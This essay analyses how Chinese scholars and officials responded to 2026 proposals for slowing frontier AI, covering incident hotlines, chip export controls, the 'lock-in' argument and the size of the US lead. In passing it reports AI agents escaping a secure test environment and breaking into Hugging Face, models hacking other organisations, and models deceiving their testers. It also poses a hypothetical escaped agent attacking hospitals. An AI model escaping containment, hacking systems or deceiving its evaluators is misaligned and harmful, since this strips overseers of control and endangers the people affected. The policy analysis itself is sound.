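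Sun also wants to make the principle more precise. Experts would divide a nuclear weapons system and its possible conflict scenarios into individual steps of deployment and decision, and look for the danger in each. A tool that sorts satellite images, for example, poses a different risk from one that recommends a launch. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial, so the two countries would have to negotiate which uses within the system to prohibit.

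Sun's list of shared risks outside the military includes loss of control over advanced AI, unexplainable models, false outputs, biological weapons, terrorism and deepfakes. He proposes a common way of grading risks that many countries could accept. He also suggests talks on unemployment and joint UN projects in areas such as disease forecasting and disaster management. Most of these proposals would not affect the development of frontier models. They could still be a useful start, since officials who have worked together on flood warnings may later find it easier to discuss a dangerous model, but those officials could equally well spend years on the easy subjects.

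Lu Chuanying of Tongji University explains how the two countries differ but makes no proposals for cooperation. In his account, the United States follows a "model-centric path" to artificial general intelligence. It concentrates money and computing power in a few companies, which try to build ever more capable models and set the world's standards by being first. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state spreads AI through factories, public services and computing networks without committing to one technical route. China's strategic documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence.

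Lu refuses to rank the American and Chinese approaches and sees risks in both. The American approach could lock the industry into one technical route, and its concentration of data and computing power worsens ethical and security problems. The Chinese approach is harder to coordinate, and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

If Lu is right, a cap on training new models would interfere more with American plans than with Chinese ones, because China could keep spreading existing models through its economy. A limit on where companies may use AI would interfere more with Chinese plans. But his description fits government policy better than Chinese laboratories. By the end of that summer, Xiao was citing the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) as now speaking publicly about artificial general intelligence. Even a country that mostly wants to use AI also needs someone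 to keep improving the models.

### Hotlines for accidents and fakes

The last two essays in the collection contain its most detailed proposals. Qi Haotian, a military affairs specialist at Peking University, fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks neither will voluntarily make concessions over military AI, and that recognising a common danger will not by itself stop them from reacting to each other's deployments. So he looks for measures they could take while still competing.

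His proposal is a communication channel with a narrow job. It would establish whether a dangerous AI incident was real, how far it had spread and whether somebody had disguised it. Officials would not use it to settle who was to blame. The Chinese edition lists what each side would send:

- when the incident happened
- which sectors it affected
- how confident the sender was about the cause
- any signs of disguise
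- what the sender had done to contain it

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in Shanghai and starts disabling computers at American hospitals. If the two governments have no channel for discussing such incidents, American officials will see an attack from China and may retaliate within hours. A channel would let Chinese officials report that the company lost control of the agent at 2 a.m., that the agent is also attacking hospitals in other countries, and that engineers have cut off the servers it started from. American experts could check some of this themselves, and if it proved accurate, the president would have a reason to wait.

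The channel would work only if Beijing knew about the escape, and a company might hide it. A government that had ordered the attack could also send the same message. Qi leaves out blame, which makes honest reporting a little easier because a government can describe an accident without confessing to anything. Even if the channel worked well, it would be used only after an agent had escaped, and it would not stop the company from training a more capable one the following week.

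Dong Ting of CISS applies a similar idea to disinformation, which she says the two countries usually discuss only by accusing each other. A convincing fake video takes minutes to make, but experts may need days or weeks to examine it, and governments may respond before they finish. Her model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct line the next year and used it during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973.

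Dong wants China and the United States to give each other a few hours to check AI-generated material before reacting. She also wants them to make their labels for AI-generated images readable across borders, so that each can trace where a fake came from. Her third suggestion is for both governments to publish more authoritative material online, so that chatbots have reliable sources on subjects such as Taiwan. This is the weakest of the three, because the two governments disagree about Taiwan, and each would probably see the other's material as propaganda.

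### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

Many of these ideas come from years of unofficial talks. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had met 14 times. The Chinese and US governments held one formal meeting on AI in the same period.

According to the introduction to the collection, over nearly seven years the two sides have published reports on each phase of the project, and each has released three reports on AI terminology. Terminology matters because *anquan* covers both safety and security, so officials could sign an agreement on "AI safety" that means different things in Beijing and Washington. Since each side issued its own reports, they help readers compare the two vocabularies but do not establish a shared one.

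The talks' effect on policy is less clear. Qi writes that unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts have had practical effects, but he gives no example. Such meetings could have helped prepare the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though neither Qi nor Sun claims that they did. CISS can reach officials through its research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. But Qi thinks the next task is to get the results of unofficial talks into decisions about military security, which implies that this does not happen reliably now.

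The participants may also be unusual. Xiao reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading, including loss of control. People who have attended such meetings for years probably understand each other better than their governments do.

### Lu and Cai's gloomier forecast

Lu had been more pessimistic the previous autumn. In the journal article *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of the China–US AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period"), Lu and Cai (2025) argued that cooperation between the governments would be extremely hard to achieve under Trump. They revised the article in September 2025, a month before the call to ban superintelligence, so it does not show their opinion of it. They did not discuss the 2023 pause letter, which had been public for more than two years.

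Most of the article is about American pressure. Lu and Cai think Washington used to be satisfied with staying ahead but now wants to make the gap permanent. Other Chinese writers have applied this idea to proposals for a slowdown. In April 2025, the United States effectively stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling two chips designed for China. In July it let sales resume if the companies handed over about 15% of the revenue. Lu and Cai argue that this apparent concession still served American interests because it helped Nvidia and AMD compete with Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

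They nonetheless see three risks serious enough to justify cooperation: military AI getting out of control, a flood of deepfakes, and AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. They propose a crisis hotline, compatible safety tests, and red lines for deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks. They also want a "predictable mechanism for restricting technology" (可预期的技术限制机制), which is the closest any of these scholars comes to proposing a cap. But the passage is about defining which technologies are high-risk, and its examples are all harmful uses. A company could train a far more capable general model without crossing any of these lines, as long as nobody used it for those purposes.

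Lu and Cai also recommend joint research on generative AI and brain-inspired computing, as an "academic bridge" that would reduce misjudgement. This would be difficult to arrange because, by Lu and Cai's own account, China and the United States are already cutting back scientific exchange. If it succeeded, it might also speed up AI development, which is the opposite of what a pause is meant to do.

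Their forecast was only partly wrong. The presidents agreed to talks eight months after the paper's final revision, but agreeing to talk about AI is much easier than agreeing to restrict it. Their expectation that unofficial contacts would survive had stronger support, because academic cooperation had continued through Trump's first term.

### The quiet reception of "Pacing the Frontier"

In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, AI company employees asked Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development. Their request reached Chinese readers about a week later, when Fortune's Chinese edition translated the magazine's report on it, Nolan (2026), *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* ("Leading figures in AI call on the US government to regulate the pace of AI development"). The translation uses *tiaokong* (调控, "regulating and adjusting") for "pacing", a word Chinese readers know from official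 talk of managing the economy. It suggests a government steering an industry, but not specifically slowing it down.

The translation also changed a remark about the signatories. In English, Nolan quoted Peter Wildeford as saying that they did not want a pause. In Chinese, Wildeford says that they do not want to halt AI research and development across the board (全面叫停), so readers could think the signatories might accept a partial or temporary halt. But the translation does make clear that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

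No Chinese international-relations scholar is known to have replied to the statement directly that summer. On 10 August CISS reposted a *China Daily* essay, *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which began instead with the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. The essay presented the model as further evidence that China was no longer merely catching up, and urged China and the United States to turn competition into cooperation.

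In the Euronews article *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. She cited the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models, China's preference for open models and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in Shanghai that July with 29 founding members and no major Western democracy. These are good reasons to doubt that the government was planning a slowdown, but she quoted no Chinese scholars.

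We can infer little from the scholars' silence. The employees addressed the US government and asked nothing of China, so Chinese professors had no particular need to answer. When Dario Amodei called for measures against China in a September essay, he drew an official reply within two days.

### Xiao's terms for the government talks

On 31 August, *Foreign Policy* published Xiao's most detailed account of what the talks should cover. The essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, which CISS reposted with a Chinese translation, does not mention "Pacing the Frontier". It discusses how a Chinese open-source model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Xiao took this as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. It is not very strong evidence, because anyone can download an open model without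 any contact between governments.

She divided the agenda into three kinds of risk, borrowing from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. The first is misuse by criminals, terrorists and others outside government. To address this, she proposed lists of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations should spare, a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and cooperation against fraud and deepfakes. A negative list would be most valuable if governments applied it to their own hackers, since terrorists would not agree to it.

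The second is malfunction, which includes an AI system escaping human control. Xiao wanted a joint technical group to meet regularly and compare how each country tests models before release, reports incidents and decides that a model is ready to publish. The last group is wider effects on society, such as those on jobs, education and children. She thought governments would find these the easiest to discuss. For emergencies, she suggested that each country first name officials the other could contact.

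Shared expectations for testing might slow some releases, for instance if both countries told companies to fix any model that could copy itself. But Xiao did not say what should happen when a model failed. The 2024 Venice statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which her colleague Fu Ying had signed, went further by allowing for a hold on further training. Xiao said experts were already discussing many of these issues at the Dialogues, and that the main obstacles were political. It is plausible that politics is the main obstacle to cooperation on fraud or watermarks, but testing for loss of control is also technically hard because models can deceive their testers.

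Her political conditions were that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, stop describing every advance as a move in a rivalry, and let scientists talk without fear for their careers or future travel. Existing chip controls could stay in place. She had not criticised Beijing in the June collection, but this time she faulted it for having no clear public agenda and so letting the United States shape the discussion. Scholars at Chinese state universities rarely publish such criticism in a foreign magazine, and the Chinese translation kept it.

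Xiao was probably too optimistic about how far the governments already agreed. She wrote that they were converging on the importance of "AI safety and security", citing two documents on AI security that the Trump administration issued in June and a speech by Xi in July. She described the American documents as dealing mainly with cybersecurity, infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. Xi also discussed these subjects but, according to MIRI, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" as well. The Chinese translation uses *anquan* for all of this, which makes the two positions look even closer than they do in English.

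### Conditions in place of a pause

The scholars who made proposals or criticised American policy attached different conditions to cooperation.

| Scholar | US technology restrictions | Development | United Nations | Closest thing to a limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Cai, October 2025 | A major obstacle | China should build its own technology and share open models with poorer countries | Rivalry is turning it into a battlefield | Red lines for certain harmful uses |
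| Xiao, June 2026 | Washington should think less about containment | Balance innovation with safety | Not mentioned | Joint discussion of safety tests |
| Sun, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Open-source technology should help poorer countries catch up | The forum for wider agreements | Red lines for AI in nuclear systems |
| Qi, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Both countries will go on modernising their forces | One of several possible forums | Conditions on the use of some weapons |
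| Xiao, August 2026 | No new ones just before talks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Shared expectations for testing before release |

None of these scholars made lifting chip controls a condition for talking about safety. They also did not claim that China had a right to develop AI without limits, although their proposals would have done little to limit it. Most of the measures they proposed would apply equally to China and the United States, and either government could adopt them without falling behind.

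These scholars were writing for two governments that had barely spoken about AI for two years, and they chose measures that both might accept. That may be the main reason they did not propose a pause. Sun doubted that the two militaries could be open with each other about strategic weapons in the near future, and a pause would need considerable openness about AI laboratories. Some of the scholars may also have opposed a pause or thought it unwise to raise one, but they did not say so.

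American officials were no more interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the US side of the talks, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington. The Chinese scholars' writings from that summer never discuss what China would do if the United States offered to stop, so they are not evidence for or against his claim.

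When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American technology-policy group, points out that neither agreed to slow anything down. The channel resembles what Xiao and Qi had recommended, but experts in both countries had discussed such ideas for years, so it is hard to trace the agreement to either scholar. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xi spoke during the visit of keeping AI under human control.

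## The suspicion that a slowdown would protect the American lead

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Within two days, Chinese officials and state newspapers were accusing him of trying to hold China back. Some experts in those newspapers went further and described the slowdown itself as a way to protect the American lead. The scientists and executives who answered the 2023 pause letter had not said this.

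Amodei's own proposals had made the accusation easy to make. He wanted Washington to withhold chips and chip-making tools, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reports. He also wanted action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a rival's. He believed these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a *Global Times* report.

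### The September replies

The Foreign Ministry's answer was fairly general. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Guo did not say whether China would accept a slowdown. The Commerce Ministry was blunter and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Castillo and Chan.

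Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the remark about open-source competition that Stan passed on. In the first *Global Times* report, she also said that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese access to American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

Another of the newspaper's articles, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies. Xin said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries. This is close to the lock-in argument, which claims that a pause would freeze the current ranking of countries with the United States on top. But Xin mainly complained that Washington cared too little about safety. He said American policymakers feared that China would catch up faster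 if the United States slowed down, and were therefore setting aside long-term risks to contain China.

Two days later, Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, told the newspaper almost the reverse. He said that American companies want a slowdown to stop their competitors from closing the gap (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). "No company will actually slow down," he added. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

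Xin and Ma can both be right, because they had different slowdowns in mind. China catches up if only American companies slow down, but falls further behind if only Chinese companies do.

Qi also quotes two trade specialists. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". He thought it gave companies an excuse for having spent so much without gaining an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation said little about slowing down. He complained that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others, and that this attitude splits the AI supply chain.

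Ma, Li and Zhou are better placed to judge how companies and countries compete than whether frontier AI is dangerous. The *Global Times* also chose them for an article whose headline called the American disagreement over slowing down "not real conflict". The article treats both Amodei's call for a slowdown and American officials' refusal of a moratorium as attempts to contain China. If both are attempts at containment, nothing an American says about the speed of AI can be evidence against the theory. How American companies and officials behave would be a better test.

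Some Western critics share the suspicion, and the *Global Times* quoted many of them, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who told his followers that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that describing AI as dangerous raised a company's valuation. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously, which few of the others did.

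### Export controls as a reason for distrust

Chinese scholars of American policy had a more substantial case, based on years of export controls. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, described that history in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), which Guancha.cn published a month before Amodei's essay. She did not discuss a pause.

Cai Cuihong said the first Trump administration mostly restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. From 2022, the Biden administration tried to limit China's overall ability to build frontier AI by controlling advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. American officials called this policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, but Cai observed that the number of protected technologies kept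 growing. In his second term, Trump has also tried to get other countries to adopt American AI. Cai named Anthropic among the companies that support strict chip controls, and thought Americans were arguing about how to compete with China rather than whether to.

Someone who accepts this history would naturally ask whether a proposed slowdown is another way to compete. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, describes a pattern that some Chinese observers see in American policy. In their view, Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when the American lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. The essay does not name these observers, but its writer takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts.

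The events of 2026 fit the pattern only in part. Washington became more interested in talks after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find software weaknesses and quickly work out how to exploit them. By then Chinese companies were perhaps six to twelve months behind. But Washington also kept its chip controls, combining guardrails with pressure. And when American executives proposed a slowdown that September, the Treasury secretary and the Speaker of the House both insisted on staying ahead of China, although by that pattern the small lead should have made them keen on limits.

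A government can also have an innocent reason to seek talks with a rival that is close behind. A country that is ten years behind cannot build a dangerous frontier model, so there is little to negotiate with it. Once it is six months behind, its models might help terrorists or escape control. Geopolitechs makes this point about Mythos, arguing that if China would soon have an equivalent, American controls alone could not keep such a model away from criminals. A government would therefore start talks at about the same time whether it wanted safety or wanted to slow its rival.

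Chip controls still make cooperation hard to believe in. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if the United States was restricting China's access to frontier compute. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, American officials focused on the misuse of AI, while the Chinese side spent much of the time criticising American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs.

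Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for discussing AI with the United States. The first was that the two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the second was that Washington should first prove that its rules bind American companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends the first principle as the basis for the talks and argues that the United States had already met most of the second. Both principles are more useful than speculation about motives, since negotiators can examine what a rule covers without knowing why someone proposed it.

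### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted above sets out the whole lock-in argument, but their remarks add up to something like this:

1. American companies are ahead of Chinese companies in frontier AI.
2. A slowdown would preserve or widen their lead.
3. Americans propose a slowdown for that reason, and safety is an excuse.
4. American companies would not slow down themselves.
5. China should therefore refuse.

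Few people dispute that American companies are ahead. Cai Cuihong noted that the developers of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, admitted in their technical report that it trailed the best closed American models.

Even if the other claims were true, China should not necessarily refuse a slowdown, since people sometimes propose good rules for selfish reasons. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, China might also be better off coming second in a slower contest than winning one that ends in disaster. The argument for refusing will mostly persuade people who think the danger is small, or that China can deal with it alone.

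### A rival six months behind

Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the leader is at level 6 today, a rival is at level 0, and both normally advance one level a month, so the rival is six months behind.

| What happens for six months | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Both stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nobody may train above level 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
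| Only the leader slows, to half speed | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The leader slows to half speed and chip controls halve the rival's speed | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the rival stops | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If both sides stop for the same length of time, the gap stays at six months. The lock-in argument is most clearly correct in this case, although the gap would also have been six months if nobody had stopped. If development is capped at the leader's present level, the rival catches up completely. Ma's accusation concerns the last row, in which the Americans continue development.

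The 2023 letter proposed capping AI development at the level of GPT-4. Zhou Hongyi estimated that Chinese companies were two years behind. If so, a six-month pause would have cut their lag to 18 months, and even an indefinite one would have let them catch up before it restricted them. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, which might have helped it retain customers, but its technical lead would have shrunk. The argument that a pause would lock in the American lead is therefore a poor objection to the letter.

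Amodei's plan is closest to the row where the leader slows and chip controls slow the rival too. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thought companies in democratic countries could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Such a slowdown would by itself use up the American lead, which the chip controls are supposed to restore. If the controls halved the rival's speed, the gap in this example would stay at six months, and if they slowed it further, the gap would grow.

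Export controls can widen the leader's advantage in chips even during a pause in training. Suppose the leader has 900,000 AI chips and the rival has 100,000, and both stop training for six months but keep buying chips. If the leader buys 300,000 and the rival buys 100,000, the leader's advantage falls from 9:1 to 6:1. If export controls limit the rival to 10,000, the advantage rises to almost 11:1. The gap between their models stays the same during the pause, but the leader can run more experiments at once when training resumes.

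The American lead in computing power seems likely to grow. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But chip controls would have this effect whether or not anyone paused, so China would not escape them by refusing to slow down.

Without a slowdown, the leader's extra chips could also speed up its research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make the American laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery.

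At that speed, the leader in the example would make 22.8 months of progress in a year, measured at the rival's pace, while the rival made 12. The gap would grow from 6 months to 16.8. If both stopped, it would stay at 6. On these numbers, an unrestricted race is worse for China's relative position than an equal stop, and much worse than a ceiling.

Chinese companies have not fallen behind like that so far. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thinks chip controls slowed them at first, but that they then adapted through better software and workarounds and cut the gap to about six months. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic attributes much of the catching up to distillation. American security agencies made the same accusation in early September. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said many AI companies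 use distillation.

Whether an equal stop would help or hurt China depends on what would happen without it. If Chinese companies would otherwise keep closing the gap, the stop would take that chance away, as Ma suspects. If AI research comes to depend mainly on the number of chips, the stop would keep China from falling further behind. Scholars who think export controls are a serious handicap ought to find the second possibility at least plausible, which gives them a reason to support a limit on training.

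### Safety or advantage

There is good evidence that Anthropic wants the United States to stay well ahead. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by enforcing export controls and preventing distillation, which strongly supports Xin's argument. In Senate testimony for the company nine months before Amodei's essay, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

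This does not show that the slowdown is a trick. Anthropic already had a policy for holding China back that did not require American companies to slow down, and adding a slowdown makes that policy less effective. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought as recently as January 2026 that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A sceptic could reply that Chinese models had also come closer to American ones by September, so the timing alone does not establish his motive.

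Amodei's wish for a bigger lead could come from concern about safety. If democracies may slow down by no more than their lead, a six-month lead allows at most six months for safety research, and a longer lead allows more. He also thought Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding. Someone who believes all this will want both chip controls and a slowdown.

From Beijing, however, that plan is hard to distinguish from an attempt to dominate, and it could undermine safety by provoking a war. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report suggesting that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

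American supporters of a slowdown have repeatedly made statements that can be quoted in support of this suspicion. Parrack argues that the United States could pace its research and still increase its lead by, for example, using twice as much compute for research as China does and the rest for safety, security and other purposes. Hal Brands makes a similar claim in the title of his article for the American think tank AEI, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), where he also calls for Chinese restraint in return.

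These promises are weak evidence of the writers' motives, because they were meant to persuade Americans who feared losing to China, and even someone who cared only about safety would have to make the same case in Washington. Parrack explicitly takes the safety argument as given and asks what the United States would lose from a slowdown. But Chinese readers see the articles too, and each assurance to Americans gives them another reason to think that a slowdown would disadvantage China.

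### Whether American companies slowed down

Ma's prediction that no company would slow down soon proved wrong, at least in its simplest form. Four days after the *Global Times* printed it, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause followed the escape of some of OpenAI's AI agents from a secure test environment, and the company resumed the work on 1 October.

The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused the training of new models after disclosing in July that their models had hacked other organisations, though they largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had performed badly in safety tests. Parrack thinks that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Anthropic delayed its work by at least six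 weeks.

Ma could fairly answer that these companies were fixing a problem, as a carmaker does when it halts a production line. They had not agreed to give up speed for caution. The Center for American Progress notes that neither company had introduced a formal pause. The only step Anthropic took alone in September was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Puel calls Anthropic's commitments the first that any laboratory had made without waiting for others, but considers them modest. Six weeks is also only about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

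The lock-in argument, though, depends more on the effect of a delay than on the reason for it. These delays held up American laboratories and left Chinese ones free to continue, which is the opposite of what Ma described.

The US government's own restrictions also fell mainly on American companies. That year it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open models from its voluntary framework for frontier AI. The Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models faced far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. This partly meets CCTV's demand that American rules bind American companies, but Chinese officials could not easily check because the framework was secret.

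A stricter version of Ma's claim may still be true, since no American company has shown that it would accept a long slowdown while its rivals kept going. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. Parrack suggests that companies might lose less than they expect, because a steadier pace could prevent accidents that would force them to stop. That would weaken Ma's prediction by giving companies a selfish reason to be careful.

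### The size of the American lead

The American lead has no single measure. Geopolitechs collected most of the following estimates in spring 2026. They include figures from the research group Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software problems.

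| Measure | American lead |
|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, best model from each country, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% to 78.8% |
| LMArena, all questions | 27.7 points |
| LMArena, expert-level tasks | 46.3 points |
| Epoch AI, average lag | About 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Amodei, lag behind Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
| Compute, from Parrack, October 2026 | About 9 to 1 |

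LMArena scores models on the Elo scale, where a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A model with a lead of 27.7 points should therefore win about 54% of the time, and one with a lead of 46.3 points about 57%, differences that many users would not notice.

A small difference in test scores can still represent months of work, so the Stanford figure does not contradict Epoch AI's. Public tests also miss unreleased models. The 2.7% figure dates from March, before the summer in which Amodei thought AI had begun to improve much faster. If progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lag amounts to twice as large a gap in ability.

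Qi cites the 2.7% gap as a reason for American anxiety, and it may well be one. But such a small gap weakens the argument that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. If the best American and Chinese models are nearly equal, a freeze would keep them nearly equal, and the United States would gain little from it except protection against being overtaken.

A narrower gap also means that a limit on model capability would affect Chinese companies sooner. In 2023, they could have worked for perhaps two years before reaching a limit set at GPT-4's level. In 2026, they would have reached a limit set at the American level in about seven months, and from then on they would have been giving up the same future models as their American rivals. As China has caught up, it has had less reason to fear that a slowdown would lock in its rank, but it also stands to lose more from one.

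Compute is different because the American advantage there is large and hard to copy. Cai Cuihong said in August that the abilities of large models spread readily but that chips and compute remain scarce. Trained models need chips to run on, and a country with more chips can put more AI to work in its companies and armed forces. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 left for running models and China has 0.5, which gives Parrack's figure of 17 times as much. A freeze on training that left export controls in place would not reduce this advantage.

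## Development first, with limits on self-changing systems, late 2026

On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which warned that AI might threaten human survival. Two months earlier, Chinese newspapers had dismissed Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Qing Yuan (青原), probably a pen name, did not call for a slowdown. Neither did the senior Chinese AI advisers who spoke in Hong Kong two weeks after the article appeared, although one of them would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals.

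### A warning in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan briefly warned that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals, and this could even endanger human survival.

*号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an explainer on the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), traces the idea of such an explosion to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, used the term to mean years of technical progress happening within months, according to the South Korean outlet inews24's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026) ("The age when AI develops AI"). They too warned of human extinction, but also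 wanted a way to reduce or suspend AI development that failed safety standards.

Party publications had been calmer earlier in the year. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, whose articles appear on *Qiushi*'s website, that panic about machines replacing people came from not understanding the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. In his essay, part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), he described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. In July, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website listed biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data as risks, but not loss of control.

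Yang and Qing Yuan can both be right, since AI need not be conscious to be dangerous. It is hard to call the November article a change of policy, because Xi Jinping had already spoken in July of preventing loss of control, and there is no sign that Chinese scholars discussed Qing Yuan's warning in the weeks after the article appeared. The article does show that a writer could describe the danger in a leading party journal in much the same terms as Western scientists.

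Qing Yuan proposed speeding up regulation to keep up with AI, without changing the pace of AI development. Governments would use AI to detect risks, trace software flaws and test systems, while industry would keep reasonable room for experiments. Regulators would set red lines and ensure that AI always stayed under human control, but Qing Yuan did not say what the red lines should be.

Since rival countries are unlikely to reach a full agreement soon, Qing Yuan recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and moving on to harder ones as trust grew. This order is sensible for ordinary diplomacy but poorly suited to the danger described in the article. Qing Yuan complained that agreeing on a single technical standard often takes years. An intelligence explosion that squeezed years of progress into months could be over before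 governments reached the harder subjects. Governments could work on the red lines at the same time, which the article does not rule out.

### Why speed comes first

Xi said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 km) in a day. The website commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-*li* horse of AI run both fast and steadily") explained that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. This explanation gives little guidance when the two conflict.

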